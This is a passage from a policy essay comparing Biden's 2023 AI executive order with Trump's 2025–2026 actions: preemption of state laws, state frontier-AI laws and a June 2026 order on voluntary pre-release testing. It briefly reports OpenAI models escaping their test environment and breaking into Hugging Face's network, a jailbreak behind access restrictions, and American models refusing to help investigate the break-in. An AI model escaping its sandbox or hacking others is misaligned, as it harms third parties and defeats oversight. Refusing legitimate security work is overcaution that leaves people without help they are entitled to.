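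Democrats Gary Peters of Michigan and Jacky Rosen of Nevada asked why agencies were using Grok when it had produced antisemitic content. Kratsios repeated that Trump's order required models to be "truth seeking and accurate". Peters also asked who would decide which state AI laws were too restrictive for a state to receive federal money, and Kratsios said that was up to the agencies. Peters asked him to promise that Michigan would not lose funds over its law against AI-generated sexual exploitation, but Kratsios did not.

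Tammy Baldwin of Wisconsin complained that Trump had cancelled more than $800 million in National Science Foundation grants. The Partnership for AI Infrastructure, a coalition of technology companies, had a similar worry. In a letter to the subcommittee, it supported the plan but asked that the federal government sustain its investment and retain its AI experts.

Democrats questioned Kratsios at a House subcommittee hearing on 14 January 2026. Stevens attacked a proposed $325 million cut to NIST, which she said would eliminate about 500 jobs. Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia asked how the government could recruit technologists after firing so many. Government Executive's *Democrats question White House tech lead* (2026) reports that Kratsios called the hiring and the firings "separate issues" and said the administration had kept proposed AI funding steady. Even steady AI funding would not help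 much if NIST lost the people who do the testing. Beyer said at the hearing that he was "pleased" that Trump had continued to support NIST and CAISI.

Lofgren (2026) told Kratsios that the plan "only minimally addressed the risks of AI". In her opening statement, she attacked Trump's campaign against state AI laws and the government's purchase of shares in companies such as Intel, which she called "socialism", but she did not contrast the plan with the order she had applauded in 2023.

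### The fight over state laws

By then, the argument had become mainly about preemption, which is federal action that overrides state laws or stops states from making them. House Republicans had tried in spring 2025 to impose a ten-year moratorium on state AI regulation. Frank Pallone, the senior Democrat on the House Energy and Commerce Committee, complained in *Opening Statement as Prepared for Delivery* (Pallone, 2025) that Republicans should have learned from the states that had already acted. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from a budget bill, but Republicans revived the idea in the autumn.

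About 80 House Democrats objected in a letter of 26 November, published by Rep. Doris Matsui's office (2025). They argued, much as Prabhakar had, that clear rules help innovation by giving people confidence, and that it would be irresponsible to stop states from acting while there were "no meaningful federal protections in place". They blamed the federal government for failing to pass, "or even seriously discuss", a comprehensive law. The claim about discussion is unfair to Congress, because Ted Lieu of California, one of the letter's main signatories, had led a bipartisan House task force that made 89 recommendations in 2024. The signatories did not mention Trump's repeal of Executive Order 14110, although the repeal had removed one of the few federal duties on AI developers.

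Trump signed his order on 11 December. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold federal broadband money from states that kept them. Lofgren said in *Ranking Member Lofgren Slams Trump White House for Illegal Plan* (2025) that it was "not lawful". Lieu argued in *REP LIEU Statement on Trump's Executive Order Restricting State Regulation of AI* (2025) that an executive order "cannot create law and cannot preempt state authority".

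Lieu is right about the general principle, but it does not settle the matter, because the president can tell his own lawyers to sue and let the courts decide. Lofgren's later objection to the funding threat was stronger. She said the administration, rather than Congress or the state legislatures, would judge which state laws were too burdensome and redirect billions of dollars accordingly. Congress decides what federal money is for, and it had set this money aside for broadband.

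The principle is slightly awkward for anyone defending Biden, because he also imposed duties by executive order. But he relied on authority Congress had already given him in the Defense Production Act, and he did not try to override the states.

Democrats introduced bills against Trump's order, though they had not written similar legislation for Biden's. In January 2026, Markey and ten other senators proposed a ban on using federal funds to carry out Trump's order, but Axios' *Senate Dems fight back on Trump's AI order* described Republican support as unlikely. Beyer, Matsui, Lieu and others introduced the GUARDRAILS Act to repeal the order, MeriTalk reported. Brian Schatz of Hawaii and Chris Murphy of Connecticut introduced a similar bill in the Senate in March, according to *Murphy, Schatz Introduce Legislation to Reverse Trump's State AI Law Moratorium*, after the White House asked Congress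 to preempt state laws by statute.

Kratsios defended preemption at the January hearing, saying that a "tremendous patchwork" of state laws favours "deep-pocketed large, Big Tech companies" that can afford to comply with all of them (Lima-Strong, 2026, *Transcript*). His argument is plausible for laws that cover every business using AI in hiring or lending decisions, but much less so for the state laws closest to Biden's reporting requirement, which are aimed at the largest developers.

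### Whether the states filled the gap

Beyer gave the usual Democratic account of state AI laws in *AI Caucus Co-Chair Beyer Response To Trump's AI Order* (2025). He said Congress had been slow to act, so the states were "wisely taking the lead". The claim is partly true, but it was premature in 2025.

California enacted SB 53, its law on frontier AI, in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026, almost a year after the repeal. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as Biden's order. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), it requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers. New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It will require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish frameworks and report incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for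 a first violation. Illinois passed its law in 2026, and it also takes effect at the start of 2027. The law firm Morrison Foerster noted in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that it is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

The state laws are in some ways stronger than the order Trump revoked. Biden's order had companies report privately to the Commerce Department, whereas these laws require developers to publish their safety plans. The laws are also harder to revoke, and the order had nothing like the Illinois audits.

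But none of the three state laws replaces the main thing the federal government lost, a requirement that developers tell it which large models they plan to train, who holds the weights and what their tests found about biological weapons. State agencies also have less use for this information, since much of the government's knowledge about weapons is classified and held by federal agencies.

The House Democrats' letter cited the companies' reactions as evidence that SB 53 was reasonable. Anthropic endorsed it, and Meta called it "a positive step". OpenAI was pleased that it offered a path towards "harmonization with the federal government", which sounds more like a request for one national rule than support for state rules. The two different deadlines for reporting incidents are a small example of the patchwork that OpenAI and Kratsios dislike, although a company with $500 million in revenue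 can presumably meet both.

California's legislature passed a bill stricter than these laws, SB 1047, in 2024, while Biden's order was still in force, so the laws are not simply a reaction to Trump. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill, which Lofgren had also opposed. She told Kratsios that she was not there to defend every state AI law and that some of the vetoed legislation had not been appropriate.

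### The dispute over the House Democratic AI commission

Lofgren's caution about state laws caused trouble within her own party. In December 2025 Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, created a commission on AI and appointed her to it with Lieu, Josh Gottheimer of New Jersey and Valerie Foushee of North Carolina. A month later the Revolving Door Project (2026) and eleven other advocacy groups wrote to Jeffries that the commission's leaders were too close to the industry. They complained that Lofgren had sided with Google against AI safety legislation in California, that Lieu had warned against regulating quickly, and that Gottheimer, a former Microsoft employee, reportedly owned millions of dollars of the company's stock.

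Their most important complaint was about preemption. Gottheimer had said House Democrats "are not against federal preemption bills, if they have appropriate carve-outs". He had not signed the November letter, though Lieu and Foushee had. His position is less unusual than the groups implied. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Ranking Member Cantwell Statement on Trump AI Executive Order* (2025), Cantwell had objected to Trump's "overly broad preemption" and asked for a bipartisan national framework, which leaves room for narrower preemption. Lieu told Axios that he was asking the White House and the industry whether they wanted regulation "coming from 17 states" or from Congress. A company would accept that bargain only if the federal law replaced at least some state laws.

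Other Democrats wanted a more populist campaign. According to Axios' *Inside Democrats' AI division* (2026), Bernie Sanders, the Vermont independent who caucuses with Senate Democrats, had proposed a moratorium on AI data centres, and Greg Casar of Texas had a bill against algorithmic pricing. Candidates for governor in New Jersey and Virginia had recently won after criticising data centres. One House Democratic aide warned that simply condemning data centres could make the party look "myopic and one-sided", and some Democrats feared losing more support in Silicon Valley.

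The advocacy groups told Jeffries that the party needed "a vision for AI policy that breaks with Trump's deregulatory vision". They asked him to appoint members with stronger records on protecting workers and consumers, but did not ask the party to restore Executive Order 14110.

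## Trump's June 2026 order on testing models before release

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which invites AI developers to let the government examine certain models before release. Warner thought Trump was partly redoing Biden's work, while the White House presented the order as a break with it. Both orders address concerns about AI and cyberattacks, but most of their provisions for developers differ.

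### How Mythos changed the administration's position

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos, a model so good at finding software flaws that the company gave access only to a small group of partners, such as banks and large technology companies. *Trump signs executive order that allows voluntary federal vetting* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Jerome Powell, the outgoing chair of the Federal Reserve, soon called an urgent meeting to warn Wall Street chief executives about Mythos. Anthropic was already in a legal fight with the administration, which had labelled the company a security threat after it refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of its models.

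By early May CAISI had agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release. Goldman reported that CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) correctly traced this testing to the Biden administration, but the testing began at the AI Safety Institute, which Biden's order did not mention.

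Kevin Hassett, the director of Trump's National Economic Council, wanted to go much further. He told Fox Business that developers should release such models only after they had been "proven safe — just like an FDA drug". Biden's order required no such approval.

### The cancelled May draft

The White House invited the leaders of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and Microsoft to watch Trump sign an order on 21 May, then called off the ceremony about three hours beforehand. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) describes a leaked draft that allowed 90 days for a voluntary review. David Sacks, who had left his White House job by then, phoned Trump that morning. He reportedly relayed industry worries that a voluntary review could become a licensing requirement, slow American companies down and give China the lead. Other technology leaders also called, according to *Trump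 Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats* (Mitchell, 2026). Trump told reporters he "didn't like certain aspects" of the draft.

Frazier and Rozenshtein accept part of Sacks's case. They agree that a company that takes part in a 90-day review releases its model later than one that doesn't, and that a voluntary programme can become the template for a compulsory one. But they think a measure this mild is worth those drawbacks, and warn that without settled rules the government would respond to the next scare in a panic. Some of Trump's own supporters wanted a stricter measure, and days before the cancelled ceremony, Steve Bannon and more than 60 allies had urged him to make testing mandatory.

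Trump signed the order twelve days later without a ceremony. Lennett (2026), in *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*, called the May draft "nearly identical", though the review period had fallen from 90 days to 30. The revision largely addresses the complaint about delay. It does little about the fear of licensing, because the draft already included the same sentence ruling out licensing.

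### How the two orders compare

The comparison below draws on the texts of Biden's order and Trump's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026).

| | Biden's order, October 2023 | Trump's order, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's role | Must report | May take part |
| What the government gets | Information about training, security and test results | Access to the model for up to 30 days |
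| Which models | Most models trained with more than 10^26 operations, until Commerce set other conditions | Models that reach a threshold on a classified test of cyber abilities |
| Risks | Biological, chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, loss of human control | Cyberattacks |
| Civil rights | Safeguards for agencies' use of AI, plus reports and guidance | No provisions |

Trump's order requires less of developers than Biden's did, but it gives the government more access to the models of companies that agree to take part. A developer's report on its own tests covers only the dangers the developer thought to look for, while government testers with access to the model can try other attacks, including ones they know about from classified work. The 30-day period comes before the developer gives the model to "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. These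 partners could include companies that run critical infrastructure, which would then have time to fix their software before the public gets the model. Biden's order did not give defenders this early access.

Trump's framework covers a much narrower range of risks than Executive Order 14110 did. A model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a pathogen would fall outside it, although CAISI's separate agreements do cover biological and chemical weapons.

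The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models the order covers, using a test whose details are secret. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute called the order "a step in the right direction" but told O'Brien that this much discretion could let the government "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic. Biden's threshold was cruder, but companies could work out for themselves whether a model crossed it.

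In its fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House says Biden took a "top-down regulatory approach" whereas Trump is working "hand-in-hand with American industry". The contrast is fair in that Biden's order imposed a duty and Trump's extends an invitation. The fact sheet also stresses that the new order creates no mandatory licensing, but Biden's didn't either, so this point separates Trump from Hassett more than from Biden. In a social media post, the White House added that it was "NOT conducting oversight of all new models", which it said would be government overreach, but Biden wasn't overseeing all new models either.

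### The compute threshold and the models of 2026

Suppose a developer trains a general-purpose model with 8 × 10^25 operations and finds that it can discover serious software flaws. Biden's definition of a dual-use foundation model included finding and exploiting such flaws as one of the dangers. But this model used only 80% of the computation that triggered the reporting requirement, so the developer would not have had to report it. Under Trump's order, the NSA could designate the model regardless of how much computation it used, but only if the developer first told the government about it. Otherwise, the government would not learn about the model under either order.

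This example is close to what happened. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, with fewer than 10^26 operations. Under Biden's original threshold, the company would not have had to report on most of them.

Mythos may have been an exception. Vladimir Nesov, replying to *backslashN's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong (backslashN, 2026), pointed out that Anthropic's statement is consistent with Mythos and the related model Fable having exceeded the threshold in Biden's order. If Mythos did, the order would have covered the model that alarmed Trump's officials.

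The threshold is weak because developers keep finding ways to get more capable models from the same amount of computation. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, said that much of the recent progress had come from better algorithms and that a threshold of 10^26 alone could miss capable models, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report. Since June the company has proposed a threshold of 10^25 for large developers. The model in the example would use eight times that much computation. McCandlish expected the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its competitors, which would count against Sacks's theory that the company wants rules that suit it.

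In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped their testing environment during an internal evaluation and broke into the network of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. State officials said the incident did not meet the reporting threshold in SB 53, California's AI safety law (Pho, 2026, *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*). McCandlish blamed the law's reliance on the 10^26 figure, which Biden's order also used.

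Biden's defenders can reasonably reply that the 10^26 threshold was provisional. Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly, so officials could have lowered the threshold or added a test of capability. It is much less certain that they would have done so in time. Commerce's draft rule of September 2024 kept 10^26, and developers usually keep their training figures secret, which makes it hard for officials to tell when a threshold is out of date.

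A capability test also has the drawback that nobody can run it until the model exists. Developers know roughly how much computation they plan to use before training starts, so Biden could ask about planned training. The Hugging Face break-in happened during a company's own testing, and a review timed for release could easily come too late for such an incident.

### How Democrats and former Biden officials responded

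In a statement from his office, Sen. Mark Warner called the new order a "rehash" but also praised "pre-deployment testing on a collaborative basis", an idea he credited to Biden's order. This is only partly right, because the collaborative testing came from the AI Safety Institute rather than the order.

Trump's order nearly matched a provision in the last three intelligence authorisation bills from Warner's committee. The provision directed the NSA to evaluate frontier models in voluntary partnerships with developers, and Warner said Trump's allies had rebuffed it in 2024 and 2025. He also feared that officials would use the partnerships to press companies into changing their products for partisan reasons, much the same worry as Londoño's.

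Beyer was more critical. He said the order "continues to allow companies to release powerful models" without meaningful evaluation and gave no clear guidance on what would happen when testers found a threat, according to JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*. Both complaints are accurate, but they also apply to Biden's order.

Rumman Chowdhury, who had been a US science envoy for AI under Biden, called the shift a "180" when Goldman interviewed her in May, before Trump signed the order. But she worried that evaluations would become "another political tool" for the administration. Buchanan, in his New York Times article with Dean Ball, looked to Congress for action. Neither Chowdhury nor Buchanan asked Trump to bring back Executive Order 14110.

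Third Way, a centre-left think tank, also wanted more lasting rules. Ruth Whittaker, its director of technology policy, said in a statement (Third Way, 2026) that regulating AI by executive order "doesn't work" because presidents since 2023 had kept building up and tearing down the rules. Her criticism applies to Biden's use of an executive order as well as to Trump's repeal of it.

### Whether the agencies could do the testing

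Warner also charged that the new order could not undo the years the administration had wasted on dismantling parts of the country's cyber defences, including the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which protects critical infrastructure. "Dismantling" is too strong for an agency that still exists, but cuts to CISA weaken Trump's own policy because his order depends heavily on the agency. The order gives CISA 30 days to issue binding directives on protecting civilian government systems and has it help design the framework for testing models.

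CAISI also has leadership and funding problems. The administration dismissed Collin Burns, a former Anthropic researcher, days after he became its head, and unnamed officials said nobody had told them of his appointment. Congress approved up to $10 million in January 2026 to expand CAISI, but the America First Policy Institute, a conservative think tank, still considered it underfunded compared with similar institutes abroad. NIST already had problems under Biden. The Washington Post found in 2024 that it was short of staff in important technical areas and that many of its buildings were in poor condition.

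Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, whom Frazier and Rozenshtein cite, noted that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, if every developer took part, testers would have about six models under review at any time with a 90-day review. With a 30-day review they would have about two, but would have to finish each in a third of the time. The order has the NSA set the threshold, which may help, but it also tells the personnel office to expand cybersecurity hiring, a sign that the government was short of the people it needed.

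### The June restrictions and the senators' letter

On 12 June, ten days after Trump signed the voluntary order, the Commerce Department required Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, including access by foreign employees inside the United States. The department cited a national security concern but did not disclose details. The concern was reportedly a narrow jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality, so within hours it switched both models off for everyone.

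The department let some trusted partners use Mythos 5 again on 26 June and lifted the restrictions on 30 June, after eighteen days of private negotiation. OpenAI also limited access to its GPT-5.6 model on 26 June after talking to officials. This chronology comes from the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), which Kirsten Gillibrand, Adam Schiff, Mark Warner, Chris Coons and Mark Kelly sent to the administration on 3 August.

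The senators called the administration's approach "ad hoc and unpredictable". They asked nine sets of questions, including what standards officials used, which laws they relied on and how a company could appeal. They also argued that customers who could lose an American model without notice would turn to Chinese ones. Their evidence was mixed. They cited a Chinese AI company's share price, which roughly doubled after the June suspension, but this is suggestive at best. They also noted that Hugging Face had to use a Chinese model to investigate its break-in because American models refused to help, but they did not show that government pressure caused those refusals.

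Their main complaint is much stronger, and some Republicans shared it. On 18 June two House Democrats, Sam Liccardo and Ted Lieu, had joined Republicans Jay Obernolte and Scott Franklin in asking Commerce to explain its legal authority and technical evaluation, according to Capitol Releases' *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls*. The episode also makes Trump's framework look less voluntary, since a developer may hesitate to decline a review by a government that can shut down its product overnight.

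The five senators did not mention Biden's order, and none of this amounts to a defence of it. Commerce acted under its export control powers, and Biden's order would not have stopped it from doing so. The senators asked for a law setting out a "public, durable, and technically grounded framework". They wrote just after the end of the 60 days Trump had given his officials to design the voluntary framework.

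### Two readings of the change

One reading is that Trump returned to an idea he should not have dropped. In 2023, two and a half years before Mythos, Biden identified AI that could find and exploit software flaws as a danger and set up a way for the government to learn about such systems. If his order had still been in force and Mythos was above its reporting threshold, Anthropic would have had to report its training plans and any relevant test results. Officials might then have had months to prepare instead of improvising in May and June.

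However, nobody can show that the reports Biden's order required would have made much difference. CAISI kept testing models after the repeal, and Anthropic disclosed Mythos's abilities and restricted access to it without that order. The reporting requirement would have been more useful with a less open developer.

The opposite reading is that events support the repeal, because Trump removed a broad order, waited until there was a specific danger, and then adopted a narrower policy to address it. That policy imposes no compulsory duty and does not rely on a threshold that many of the best models of 2026 would have fallen below. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026) rejects the idea that Trump was simply borrowing from Biden, and emphasises that his order ruled out an FDA for AI.

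This is a reasonable defence of the new order's design, but it is less convincing as a defence of the sixteen months without a reporting requirement. Waiting for a visible danger worked tolerably well because the first company to announce such a danger chose to hold its model back, which Trump's officials could not have counted on in January 2025. They could also have kept the reporting requirement while they worked out a better test, since companies can give voluntary access to their models and still be required to report on them.
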